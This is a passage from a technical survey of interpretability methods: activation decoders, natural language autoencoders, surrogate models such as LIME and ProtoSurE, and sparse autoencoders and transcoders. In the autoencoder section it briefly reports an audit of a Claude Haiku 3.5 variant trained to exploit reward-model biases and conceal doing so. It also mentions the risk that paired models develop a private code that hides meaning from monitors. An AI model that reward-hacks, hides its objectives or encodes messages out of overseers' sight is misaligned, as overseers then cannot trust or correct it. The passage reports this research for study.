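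Li and colleagues next gave the source model facts that the decoder lacked. They invented people with a country, a favourite food and four other attributes, and trained the source model on their biographies. The decoder named the right country 72 per cent of the time when the attributes matched what the names suggested, but 3 per cent of the time when the attributes were shuffled among the people. In a third version, the attributes were imaginary, and the decoder scored zero on all six, although the source model had learned them.

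They also reversed the test by training the decoder, but not the source model, on the imaginary facts. A faithful decoder should then have had none of these facts to report, but its answers matched them for 12 to 45 per cent of questions, depending on the attribute. Guessing may explain the lowest scores, because the decoder seems to have been trained on a version of the facts with at most ten possible answers per attribute. The highest scores are hard to explain unless the decoder recovered the person's name from the activation and recalled the facts from its own training.

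Karvonen and colleagues repeated the shuffled test with their own version of the data and had more success. Their oracles for open models answered about 14 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 5 per cent for an untrained copy of the source model. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35 per cent. These oracles had not been trained on the biographies, so some information from the source model must have reached them through the activations.

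It is hard to tell how much better a perfect decoder would score, because the activation may not contain the relevant fact. The source model had read only "My name is" and a name, and it might not retrieve a person's favourite food until someone asks about it.

Using a decoder from a different model family would make it easier to find facts that only one of the two models has learned. But when Li and colleagues trained Ministral to decode Llama's activations, it scored between 0.00 and 0.20 on the six kinds of question in the table. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) reports better results across families from training a small adapter for each source model. The adapter converts that model's activations into inputs for a shared decoder.

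### Descriptions trained by reconstruction

A newer kind of decoder needs no questions. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two models together at Anthropic. One receives a single activation h and writes a short description z. The other, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to recover the activation. Both learn to reduce the squared error

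‖h − reconstruction(z)‖².

Before this, both models are trained on summaries written by Claude, because without that step some runs began producing garbled text even as the reconstructions improved. After training, the autoencoders recovered 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the activations.

The decoder receives no question from which it could guess a plausible answer. But training rewards any text that helps rebuild the activation, including a quotation from the input. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained a reconstructor that received only the last 12 tokens of the source text. It recovered 64 per cent of the variance, compared with about 80 per cent for an autoencoder that read the activations at those 12 positions. Much of a good reconstruction score can therefore come from repeating the input.

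A description can also single out an activation without saying much about it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an early system whose descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time, although linear probes were better at classifying the same activations. The two models might even develop a private code in which false wording helps the reconstructor. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found that this happened consistently in an artificial setting where the truth was known. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of it in their own autoencoders, since paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French barely affected the reconstructions, but they found many false claims about the input in the descriptions. Claims about the input's general theme were more reliable than names or quotations,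 and claims were also more reliable when they recurred at several neighbouring tokens.

### What a convincing test needs

To show that a decoder reports what is in the source model, an experiment needs three things:

- a baseline that sees only the text,
- facts that the source model knows and the decoder does not,
- a check that changing the activation changes both the description and the source model's behaviour.

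The text-only baseline needs a capable model. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to identify a blogger's age group, the period of a book and an essay writer's native language. For almost all of 32 phrasings of the question, Qwen did better when given an autoencoder's descriptions of its activations than when given the documents themselves. This suggests that Qwen's activations contain information that is missing from its answers. But Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the documents alone, so the clues were in the text. The decoder, a retrained copy of Qwen, may have inferred some of the answers from text it had recovered.

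Activation oracles produced a similar result. When Bauer and colleagues asked an oracle why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning, its answers scored 2.10 out of 5, which was better than Qwen3-8B did when given the full text. They did not report how a stronger model would do with the same text.

A harder task is to predict how a source model's behaviour would change if someone edited its prompt. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), three strong language models predicted these changes in Gemma 3 27B from the transcript alone, with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.82. None did better when given tools that read activations, including a natural language autoencoder, and one did significantly worse with the autoencoder.

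Whether a decoder's weights already contain a fact can depend on which model it was copied from. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues audited a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had been trained in an earlier study to exploit biases in the system that scored its answers and to hide that it was doing so. The autoencoder's descriptions helped an automated investigator find the cause of this behavior without access to the training data. But the decoder had started as a copy of the audited model, so its own weights may already have contained information about the biases. Bazzani and Mossing avoided this problem in their secret-word tests by starting the decoder from the ordinary Qwen.

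Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the descriptions are linked to behaviour by editing them. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the description of its activation at the end of the line mentioned a rabbit. They changed the rabbit to a mouse, along with related words, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two reconstructions to Claude's activation. When this worked, which was only about half the time, Claude ended the next line with "mouse" or "house" instead of "rabbit". Even then, the added vector might have promoted the word "mouse" without changing any plan.

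In another experiment, Claude had to give an odd number, but the system prompt said that even numbers earned a reward, and Claude nearly always gave an even one. Replacing "reward" with "penalty" in the description of Claude's activations produced a vector that made odd answers much more common, and a random vector had less effect. The edit did not mention odd numbers, so the vector could not simply have promoted the answer. However, Claude's original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the public version of the model.

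They also changed the activations using a vector that represents being tested. Adding it made the descriptions mention testing more often in all six evaluations. In three other evaluations, subtracting it reduced both these mentions and Claude's own remarks about being tested. But a decoder that detects a strong signal a researcher has added may still miss a weaker one that arises on its own.

The table compares the three kinds of decoder on these tests.

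| Decoder | Beats a reader of the text | Reports facts it did not know | Description and behaviour change together |
|---|---|---|---|
| LatentQA, as tested by Li and colleagues | No | No, 0% on imaginary facts | Not tested |
| Activation oracles | On one task, against Qwen3-8B | Sometimes: 21% of secret words, 14–35% of shuffled facts | Not tested |
| Natural language autoencoders | Against Qwen3-8B, but not Opus 4.8 | Sometimes, in secret-word tests | Yes, for planted signals |

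The secret-word models would allow all three tests in one experiment. A researcher could find a direction that separates the model whose word is "moon" from the one whose word is "gold", and use it to alter the "moon" model's activations. The decoder should then answer "gold", and the model's hints to the user should start to describe gold.

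## Surrogate models that stand in for the source model

Decoders need the source model's activations, which companies that sell access to a language model rarely provide. A researcher who sees only the outputs can study a surrogate instead. The surrogate can be a simple model trained to copy the source model's answers, or an open language model that already behaves like the source model.

### Fitting a simple model around one input

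Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced the best-known early method, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). It explains one prediction at a time. For a classifier that has labelled a review as positive, LIME works as follows:

1. Make many copies of the review, each with a random set of words deleted.
2. Run the classifier on every copy and record the probability of "positive".
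3. Choose a small number of words and fit a weighted sum that predicts these probabilities from which of the words are present.
4. Show the user the words and their weights.

The fit in step 3 minimises

Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z′))², with π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²).

Here x is the original review, z is one of the copies, f(z) is the classifier's output and g(z′) is the weighted sum, where z′ records which words the copy contains. D measures how far the copy is from the original, and π makes closer copies count more. The result describes the classifier only near this review, so a word that matters in this review may not matter in others.

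In the invented example below, the review is just "Not bad", and the fit includes a constant and counts all four copies equally. The best weighted sum is 0.275, plus 0.35 if "not" is present and 0.05 if "bad" is present.

| Words kept | Classifier's probability | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
| not, bad | 0.90 | 0.675 |
| not | 0.40 | 0.625 |
| bad | 0.10 | 0.325 |
| none | 0.50 | 0.275 |

In the classifier, "bad" lowers the probability by 0.40 on its own and raises it by 0.50 after "not". A weighted sum has only one weight for the word, so the fit averages the two effects to 0.05, which makes "bad" look almost irrelevant. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the classifier is highly non-linear even near the input. They suggest measuring the error on the altered copies and showing it to the user. Here the fit is off by 0.225 on every copy,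 which is a clear warning that the explanation is unfaithful.

LIME can still expose a bad classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94 per cent accuracy on held-out examples. The words with large weights included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism class. The held-out examples had the same headers, so the accuracy score did not reveal that the classifier relied on them.

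### Training a readable copy

LIME fits a new surrogate for every prediction, whereas a global surrogate is a single model that imitates the source model on all inputs of a given kind. In *Making Sense of LLM Decisions*, Wei, Fazli and Zhu (2026) built a global surrogate for text classification, called ProtoSurE. They trained it on texts that the source model had labelled, so they did not need the correct labels.

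ProtoSurE splits a text into sentences, and a pretrained network called an encoder turns each sentence into a vector. ProtoSurE then measures how similar each vector is to a set of prototypes, which are vectors that stand for typical sentences in the training texts. A linear classifier multiplies each similarity by a weight and adds up the results. In an example from Wei and colleagues, a hotel review has three sentences:

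| Sentence is about | Closest prototype | Similarity | Weight for "positive" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A spotless room | Cleanliness | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Helpful staff | Service | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| A good breakfast | Breakfast | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.45 |

The total for "positive" is 2.02, against 0.45 for "negative". A reader can follow this sum, but the similarities come from the encoder, which is an opaque network.

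ProtoSurE gave the same label as the source model for 89.6 per cent of texts on average, across four open language models and four datasets. The detailed results for three of the models range from 70.2 per cent, for Llama 3.2 3B on an encyclopedia dataset, to 98.6 per cent, for Qwen2.5 7B on hotel reviews. ProtoSurE also needed few training examples. On hotel reviews labelled by Llama 3.1 8B, agreement reached 96.5 per cent with 128 training texts and 98.4 per cent with 1,024.

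A surrogate's fidelity, the share of texts on which it agrees with the source model, is partly due to both models being right. With two labels, two models that are each correct 95 per cent of the time and make unrelated errors will agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5 per cent of texts. A high average can also hide disagreement on rare labels. If the source model labels 95 per cent of reviews as positive, a surrogate that always answers "positive" has 95 per cent fidelity. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of methods for evaluating explanations, therefore describes measuring fidelity separately for each class when the data are unbalanced.

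The small share of behaviour that a surrogate misses may be the most important part. *Faithful to What?* (2025) fitted linear surrogates to neural networks that predict numbers. In several cases, the surrogate closely matched the network's outputs but predicted the real data worse than the network did, and sometimes worse than a linear model trained directly on the data. The surrogate had missed whatever made the network better than a linear model.

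Wei and colleagues tested more than output fidelity by deleting sentences from the source model's input. Across three models, deleting the sentences that ProtoSurE ranked highest lowered the source model's confidence in its answer by 0.192 on average, compared with 0.138 for the best of four older attribution methods. This is direct evidence that the ranking reflects something the source model uses. For GPT-4o-mini on hotel reviews, however, the drop was only 0.005. The ranking there also scored −0.24 on a measure of how well it matched the effects of deletion, where a useful ranking should score above zero. The alternatives scored lower, between −0.29 and −0.37.

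Another of their experiments shows that a surrogate can match the source model's outputs almost as well without being told which words that model relied on. By default, ProtoSurE receives scores for how much each token influenced the source model, and uses them to decide which words to emphasise. Without these scores, its agreement with Llama 3.1 8B's labels fell only from 91.9 to 91.1 per cent, and the loss was similar for other models.

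### The word and the exclamation mark

Suppose that in a set of restaurant reviews, every review containing the word "excellent" also contains an exclamation mark, and vice versa. The source model labels a review as positive if it contains the word, and the surrogate does so if it contains the mark. They agree on every review in the set, so output fidelity is 100 per cent.

Let a be 1 if the word is present and 0 if not, let b be the same for the mark, and suppose that both models compute a score

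s = w₁a + w₂b − 2,

with a positive label when s is above zero. In these reviews a always equals b, so s = (w₁ + w₂)a − 2. Only the sum of the weights affects the score. The source model has weights (4, 0) and the surrogate has (0, 4), and no amount of further training on such reviews would give the surrogate a reason to change. A training method that prefers small weights would settle on (2, 2), which also fits perfectly and is also wrong about the source model.

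Reviews that separate the two cues expose the difference:

| Review | Source model | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| The food was excellent! | positive | positive |
| The food was cold. | negative | negative |
| The food was excellent. | positive | negative |
| The food was cold! | negative | positive |

The models here disagree on every review that contains only one of the two cues, whereas the two programs for adding whole numbers gave the same result for every input and differed only in their internal steps. If one review in 100 in the test set had the word without the mark, output fidelity would still be 99 per cent, and a researcher might dismiss the exceptions as noise.

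DFKI, a German research centre for artificial intelligence, lists a metric called internal fidelity for this purpose. It compares explanations of the two models for the same input, for instance by checking whether the same words have the highest attributions. In the example, the highest attribution would go to "excellent" in one model and to the exclamation mark in the other, so the overlap would be zero. DFKI also describes a robustness test, which measures agreement before and after small changes to the inputs. The changes must separate "excellent" from the exclamation mark, though, because replacing "food" with "soup" in every review would leave the agreement at 100 per cent.

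A surrogate trained only on natural text inherits every correlation in that text. LIME largely avoids this problem because it deletes words at random, so many of its copies contain one cue without the other, but it also tests the source model on broken sentences that nobody would write.

### Explaining a closed model with an open one

Researchers may use an open language model as a surrogate for a closed one because it was trained on similar text, can do the same tasks, and can be freely studied with probes and patching. But it wasn't trained to imitate the closed model, so researchers have to measure how similar the two are.

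Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, did this at Meta. Their method relies on the fact that some interfaces return the log-probabilities of the most likely next tokens, which reveal something about the model's last activation. Let h be that activation, after the final rescaling, and let u(t) be the column of the unembedding matrix for token t, so that the logit of t is h·u(t). The log-probability of t is this logit minus the softmax term, called C here, which depends on the whole vocabulary. Someone who sees only a few log-probabilities cannot work out C, and so cannot recover the logits. But C is the same for every token. If the model has to answer "true" or "false", subtracting one log-probability from the other removes it:

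ℓ = log p(true) − log p(false) = h·(u(true) − u(false)) = h·v.

The difference ℓ is called the log-odds. When ℓ is 2, "true" has e² ≈ 7.4 times the probability of "false". The equation shows that the log-odds are a projection of the last activation onto a fixed vector v, the readout direction.

The same step works for interventions. If deleting a sentence from the prompt changes the last activation from h to h′, the change in log-odds is

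Δℓ = h·v − h′·v = (h − h′)·v = ‖h − h′‖ ‖v‖ cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the shift and the readout direction. For a given model and task, ‖v‖ is constant, so the effect of deleting a sentence depends on the size of the shift and its alignment with v.

In a two-dimensional example, v = (1, 0) and h = (3, 1), so ℓ = 3. Deleting one sentence moves the activation to (3, 6), a shift of size 5, but ℓ stays at 3 because the shift is perpendicular to v. Deleting a different sentence instead moves the activation to (1, 1), a shift of only size 2, but ℓ falls to 1 because the shift is parallel to v. With a closed model, a researcher can observe Δℓ but not the shift's size and alignment separately.

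The derivation is exact for one pair of tokens. In practice, Chlenski and colleagues summed the probabilities of nine spellings of each answer, such as "true", "True" and "TRUE", and found that the result correlated closely with the single-pair value.

### Eleven models on one reading test

They compared eleven models from four families: four sizes of Qwen 2.5, four Llama models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. They ran the Qwen models and Llama 3.1 8B on their own hardware, where they could read the activations. They accessed the other six through interfaces and treated them as closed, even though three of these were large Llama models whose weights are public.

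The main test was BoolQ, a set of 3,270 prompts that each contain a passage and a question to be answered "true" or "false". For every prompt, they deleted one sentence at a time, including sentences in the instructions and the question itself, and recorded the change in log-odds as that sentence's attribution. This gave 27,516 attributions per model. They measured agreement between two models by r², the squared correlation, which is the share of the variation in one model's attributions that a straight-line function of the other's accounts for. r² doesn't depend on scale, which is useful because log-odds go beyond 30 in GPT-4.1 but stay below 10 in Llama 3.1 8B.

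| Quantities compared | Median r² |
|---|---|
| Log-odds in two models (prediction agreement) | 0.718 |
| Effects of deleting a sentence in two models (attribution agreement) | 0.451 |
| Effects of deleting a single word in two models | 0.168 |
| Attention to each segment in two open models | 0.904 |
| Size of the activation shift in two open models | 0.843 |
| Alignment of the shift in two open models | 0.201 |
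| Attention in an open model, effect of deletion in another model | 0.002 |

A pair of models therefore agreed much more on the answer than on which sentences it depended on, and they agreed least on single words. The open models give identical results every time and their agreement fell just as sharply, so random variation in the interfaces doesn't explain the low figure for words.

### The floor and the ceiling

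An r² of 0.451 is hard to interpret without knowing the lowest and highest plausible values. Two models could agree to some extent without responding to the sentences' content. To measure how much, Chlenski and colleagues shuffled one model's attributions among segments that had something in common and recalculated r². The table shows the medians.

| Attributions shuffled among segments with | All segments | Passage sentences only |
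|---|---|---|
| No shuffle | 0.451 | 0.404 |
| Nothing in common | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| The same role and position in the prompt | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Also the same correct answer | 0.086 | 0.010 |
| Also the same answer from each model | 0.175 | 0.017 |

The floor of 0.175 comes from the question. Deleting the question moves each model away from the answer it gave, so anyone who knows the two answers can predict the direction of both effects without reading the text. Passage sentences have a floor near zero, so 0.404 is a better measure of agreement about evidence in the passage.

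The ceiling comes from noise. Hosted models don't always return the same numbers for the same prompt, and two noisy measurements can't correlate perfectly even if the underlying signals are identical. If a model's attributions in two separate runs have a correlation of ρ, then ρ is the share of their variance that is reproducible. For a source model T and a surrogate S,

r² ≤ ρ(S) ρ(T).

Each model was run five times. Across those runs, ρ was 1 for the open models, 0.953 for GPT-4o and 0.958 for GPT-4.1. The lowest ceiling on agreement for any pair of models was therefore 0.953 × 0.958 = 0.913. Dividing each pair's result by its ceiling raises the median only from 0.451 to 0.455, so noise between runs explains almost none of the disagreement between models.

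The repeated runs also showed that a hosted model can change without notice. Gemini's outputs were identical in all five runs, but its attributions correlated at only 0.925 with those collected about two months earlier. An explanation of a hosted model may therefore apply only to the version the researcher tested.

### Agreement within each label

The revised version of the study shows that much of the gap between 0.718 and 0.451 comes from pooling questions whose correct answer is "true" with those whose correct answer is "false". This makes the gap weaker evidence that models give the same answers for different reasons.

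Suppose that two models have average log-odds of +5 on the true questions and −5 on the false ones, and that half of the questions are true. Each model's log-odds vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 2, independently of the other model's. Across all the questions, the variance of each model's log-odds is 25 + 4 = 29 and their covariance is 25, so r² = (25/29)² = 0.74. Within either group of questions, r² is zero, so the pooled figure reflects only that both models usually answer correctly.

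Attributions don't get this boost. They are differences between two log-odds for the same question, so a constant such as the +5 cancels.

Chlenski and colleagues recalculated both measures on narrower sets of prompts. The last column gives the number of model pairs, out of 55, in which prediction agreement was higher.

| Prompts | Prediction agreement | Attribution agreement | Pairs with prediction higher |
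|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 | 55 |
| Correct answer is "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 | 52 |
| Correct answer is "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 | 19 |
| "True", and both models correct | 0.214 | 0.559 | 3 |
| "False", and both models correct | 0.197 | 0.508 | 2 |

Within each label, the gap nearly closes, and it reverses when the comparison is further limited to rows where both models are correct. In those rows the models give the same answer to every question, so prediction agreement measures only how similar their confidence is. Selecting only correct answers also narrows the range of log-odds, which tends to lower r². The reversal therefore doesn't mean that the models agree more about their reasons than about their answers. Chlenski and colleagues present this comparison as a diagnostic to report alongside the pooled results.

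An earlier abstract of *Surrogate Fidelity*, for a 2026 workshop, called prediction agreement "necessary but insufficient" for transferring findings from one model to another. The revised abstract drops the claim that agreement is necessary. This change fits the last two rows of the table, where models with very different confidence still relied on similar sentences.

The comparison between the two measures is therefore weaker than it first seemed, but attribution agreement stayed between 0.43 and 0.56 on these subsets, well below the ceiling. A linear prediction from one model's attributions leaves about half of the variation in another's unexplained. Prediction agreement is still a good way to choose between surrogates, because the two pooled measures had a rank correlation of 0.94 across the 55 pairs. A model that gives more similar answers usually relies on more similar sentences too.

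Agreement also depends on the intervention, so evidence that two models react alike to a missing sentence doesn't show that they react alike to new instructions. In a separate test on 400 reasoning questions, Chlenski and colleagues replaced the instructions at the start of the prompt with other instructions for the same task. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 had a prediction agreement of 0.84 under the new instructions, but the agreement between the shifts that the change produced in each model was only 0.095.

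### Why similar attention proves little

Attention weights control how much each token position draws on earlier ones. They are easy to plot, and similar plots from two models can look like evidence of a shared mechanism. In the Meta study, the average attention to each segment was the most stable quantity, with a median r² of 0.904. The smallest Qwen model attended to much the same segments as the larger Qwen models, although its answers and attributions were unlike those of any other model. If models that behave so differently can have nearly the same attention pattern, researchers can't learn much from the pattern about what produces the behaviour.

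The figure of 0.002 slightly understates how informative attention is. Attention weights are never negative, so they can't be expected to predict the signed effect of deleting a sentence, which can push the answer in either direction. When Chlenski and colleagues ignored the direction of the effect, average attention in one model explained 0.199 of the variation in the size of the effect in another. Some of that came from the question, which attracts a lot of attention and has a large effect in every model. For passage sentences alone, the figure was 0.136, or 0.114 after adjusting for the greater attention that long sentences receive.

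The size of the activation shift did much better on the same test. For passage sentences, it explained 0.425 of the variation in the size of the effect in another model. Across all segments, the figure was only 0.108, because deleting an instruction moves the activation a long way but hardly changes the answer. So some internal measurements on an open model help predict how much a sentence matters to a closed one, but they are less useful for predicting which way it pushes the answer.

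The result also depends on how the researcher combines attention weights from many heads and layers. Averages and maximums gave fairly similar scores, but attention rollout, which multiplies the weights through successive layers to follow the flow of information, was almost unrelated to either (r² of at most 0.054). All three were stable from model to model but predicted attributions poorly, so two models can agree closely on a score that has little to do with what drives their answers.

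### Finding the sentence that GPT-4o relied on

A median over thousands of prompts may hide some on which the surrogate works well. Chlenski and colleagues looked for these using Qwen 2.5 14B as a surrogate for GPT-4o. For each passage sentence, they calculated its support, which is how much deleting it weakens the answer that Qwen gave:

support = Δℓ × sign(ℓ).

If Qwen answers "false" with ℓ = −4, and deleting a sentence changes ℓ to −1, then Δℓ = −4 − (−1) = −3 and the sentence's support is 3. The prompts were ranked by the support of their highest-scoring sentence. This ranking needs no information about GPT-4o, so a researcher could do it before querying the closed model.

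In the third of prompts with the highest support, the passage sentence that most influenced Qwen also most influenced GPT-4o 82 per cent of the time, compared with 47 per cent in the remaining prompts. In the high-support prompts, a passage sentence chosen at random would match GPT-4o's most influential sentence 29 per cent of the time, and the one sharing the most words with the question would match 63 per cent of the time. The word-overlap rule therefore achieves much of Qwen's success on these prompts without using a model, but it falls 19 percentage points short.

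The pattern held for all six models accessed through interfaces. Qwen, used as the surrogate, matched them 76 to 86 per cent of the time on high-support prompts and 43 to 53 per cent on the rest. Two hosted models matched each other 78 per cent of the time on the same high-support prompts, so the open surrogate did about as well as a second closed model would have.

Qwen's answers were not better supported when it was more confident. The median match over the six models was slightly lower on the third of prompts where Qwen was most confident (57 per cent) than on the rest (61 per cent). A model can be confident in an answer that doesn't rest on any one sentence.

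The surrogate answers "true" to between 82 and 86 per cent of the high-support prompts, usually because one sentence in the passage states the answer. A "false" answer often depends on what the passage leaves out, so deleting sentences one at a time can't attribute it to any of them. High support helped much less among prompts that Qwen answered "false", with a match of 53 to 68 per cent for high-support prompts and 44 to 52 per cent for the rest.

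The surrogate was also least reliable when the closed model was wrong. On high-support prompts, the match was 66 to 80 per cent when both models gave the same wrong answer, but only 40 to 49 per cent when Qwen was right and the closed model was wrong, which was no better than on low-support prompts. An auditor investigating why a closed model made a mistake would often be looking at these cases.

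### How far the results reach

The Meta study uses only constrained questions with a small set of answers, mostly multiple-choice or true-or-false. Results on the other benchmarks were broadly similar, but the method has no equivalent yet for open-ended writing, where no single pair of tokens represents the model's decision. Most of the evidence comes from deleting parts of the input, which shows what an answer depends on but not which heads or neurons compute it. Deletion can also leave an odd prompt that the models would never receive in use. Testing whether a circuit transfers would require patching inside both models, which is impossible when one is closed. Training a sparse surrogate with connections to the activations of the model it explains is a stricter approach, but it also requires access to those activations.

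Chlenski and colleagues also excluded some of the cases in which a hosted model was most certain. The interfaces returned only the 19 most likely tokens, and when a model was nearly sure of "true", sometimes no spelling of "false" was among them. These exclusions removed about a quarter of the segments for pairs involving GPT-4.1.

The closed models in the study are older, and it could not include the Claude or GPT-5 families, because their interfaces do not provide log-probabilities. Estimating the log-odds by asking the same question repeatedly and counting the answers would take many queries. At log-odds of 10, well within GPT-4.1's range, "false" would come up about once in 22,000 attempts, and a researcher would have to repeat the whole count to measure the effect of each deleted sentence.

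## Sparse replacement models and whether they keep the mechanism

A replacement model has to match the source model's intermediate results as well as its answers, because each sparse approximation supplies the input to later parts, while a surrogate such as ProtoSurE has to match only the answers. This leaves less room for a different mechanism to give the same answers, but it doesn't rule one out.

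### Sparse autoencoders

Single neurons are awkward units for a replacement model because many respond to several unrelated things. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, and each concept has its own direction in activation space. Only a few concepts apply to any one token, so the directions can overlap with little interference.

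A sparse autoencoder tries to recover these directions. It turns an activation x into a long list of numbers z, most of them zero, and rebuilds the activation from the list:

z = f(W_enc x + b_enc), x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec.

Each entry of z is the strength of one feature, and the matching column of W_dec is that feature's direction. The list is often 16 to 64 times as long as the activation. The function f sets many of the entries to zero. Some versions use ReLU, while others keep only the K largest values (TopK) or the values above a learned threshold (JumpReLU). Training typically minimises

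‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |z_j|,

where the first term is the reconstruction error, the second is the sparsity penalty and λ sets the balance between them.

Suppose that x = (3, 4) and the autoencoder has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can rebuild x exactly by giving the first two features strengths of 3 and 4, at a penalty of 7λ, or by giving the third a strength of 5, at a penalty of 5λ. Training favours the option with the lower penalty, even if the network stored two separate concepts with strengths 3 and 4.

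### Random networks and random features

Researchers often judge features by an automated interpretability score. A language model reads passages in which a feature is active and writes a description of the feature. A language model then uses the description to judge whether the tokens marked in other passages are the ones on which the feature is active. A high score means the description predicts where the feature is active.

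In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and, as a baseline, on copies with randomized weights. In many settings, features from the trained and randomized models had similar automated interpretability scores. The gap was wider for the smallest models, and an earlier study of one-layer transformers had found that such scores separated trained networks from random ones well. When Heap and colleagues gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, the scores fell to about chance.

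Random layers still keep different words apart, as in the probing experiments, so an autoencoder can find a feature that responds to a single word, and such a feature is easy to describe. Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens activated each feature. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, while those in the random copies still responded to only one or a few. They conclude that the scores don't measure how abstract a feature is, and they explicitly don't claim that autoencoders find nothing extra in trained models. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) supports that reading with a follow-up experiment, which found only small similarities between the features of the original Pythia-70M and those of a randomised copy.

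Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the source model trained and randomised part of the autoencoder instead. One version fixed the autoencoder's feature directions at random values, another fixed the patterns that activate its features, and a third held the directions close to their random starting points. These restricted versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, while fully trained autoencoders scored 0.90. On a test of editing the model's knowledge, the restricted versions scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones 0.72. In artificial data with 3,200 known features, some common and some rare, three of four autoencoder designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, almost all of them common.

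The learned features also depend on the random seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that autoencoders for one layer of Llama 3 8B shared just 30 per cent of their features when only the seed differed. A list of features can therefore describe an activation accurately even if other lists do too, and even if the network's later layers don't rely on those features.

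### From contents to computation

A transcoder has the same structure as a sparse autoencoder but a different target. It reads the input to a feedforward block and predicts the block's output m:

z = f(W_enc x + b_enc), m̂ = W_dec z + b_dec.

Training minimises ‖m − m̂‖² plus a sparsity penalty.

| Model | Reads | Has to reproduce |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | An activation | The same activation |
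| Per-layer transcoder | The input to one feedforward block | The output of that block |
| Cross-layer transcoder | The input to every feedforward block | The outputs of all the blocks, using features from the same layer and earlier ones |

Transcoders make it easier to trace a computation. An autoencoder feature's effect on a feedforward block's output passes through the block's non-linear neurons, so it depends on which other features are active. A transcoder replaces the block with features that each add a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by the feature's activation. Later features take weighted sums of the stream as input.

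In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) writes that he underestimated how big a change it was to move from autoencoders to transcoders. An autoencoder's features describe what an activation contains. If they are readable and reconstruct the activation, the description is valid, even if it is inconvenient for studying the computation. A transcoder is a claim about how a block computes its output from its input, and that claim can be false even when the outputs are right.

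Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, compared an autoencoder and a transcoder on a network whose units they knew. They trained a small language model on children's stories and allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each feedforward block to be active at once. They then gave both methods the correct number of features and the correct sparsity for one layer. The transcoder's features were closer to the neurons' output vectors, with an average cosine similarity of 0.709, compared with 0.465 for the autoencoder. The transcoder's normalised error was only 1 per cent, but a similarity of 0.709 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees.

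### Features that write to several layers

Networks often strengthen the same information in layer after layer, so per-layer transcoders produce a chain of nearly identical features. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features for the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". They used cross-layer transcoders to merge such chains.

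A feature in a cross-layer transcoder reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the feedforward outputs of that layer and every later one. If r(l) is the input to the feedforward block in layer l,

z(l) = JumpReLU(W_enc(l) r(l)),

m̂(l) = Σ W_dec(k→l) z(k),

where the sum runs over layers k from 1 to l. Training minimises

Σ ‖m(l) − m̂(l)‖² + λ Σ tanh(c ‖d_i‖ z_i).

The first sum runs over layers and the second over features. The vector d_i consists of all the vectors that feature i writes, one for each layer, joined end to end, and c is a constant. The tanh function rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so the penalty is close to a count of active features.

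The largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and its normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5 per cent. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the figures were 30 million features, 235 active and an error of 21.7 per cent. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the feedforward blocks of the 18-layer model with the transcoder, the resulting model's top prediction matched the original's in 50 per cent of cases. They excluded the easiest cases by testing only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence.

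### Building an attribution graph

A replacement model that gives a different answer half the time is a poor guide to any particular answer. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a corrected copy for each prompt, called a local replacement model, and draw its computation as an attribution graph:

1. Run the source model on the prompt. Save its attention patterns and the factors it uses to rescale activations, and hold both fixed from then on.
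2. Replace the output of every feedforward block with the transcoder's reconstruction.
3. At every layer and token, add back the difference between the real output and the reconstruction. These constants are the error terms.
4. For each active feature and for the predicted token, work backwards to find how much each earlier feature, input token and error term contributed.
5. Delete the parts of the graph that have little influence on the prediction.
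6. Change some of the remaining features in the source model and check whether the effects agree with the graph.

With attention fixed, the contribution of feature s to the input of feature t is

A(s→t) = z_s w(s→t),

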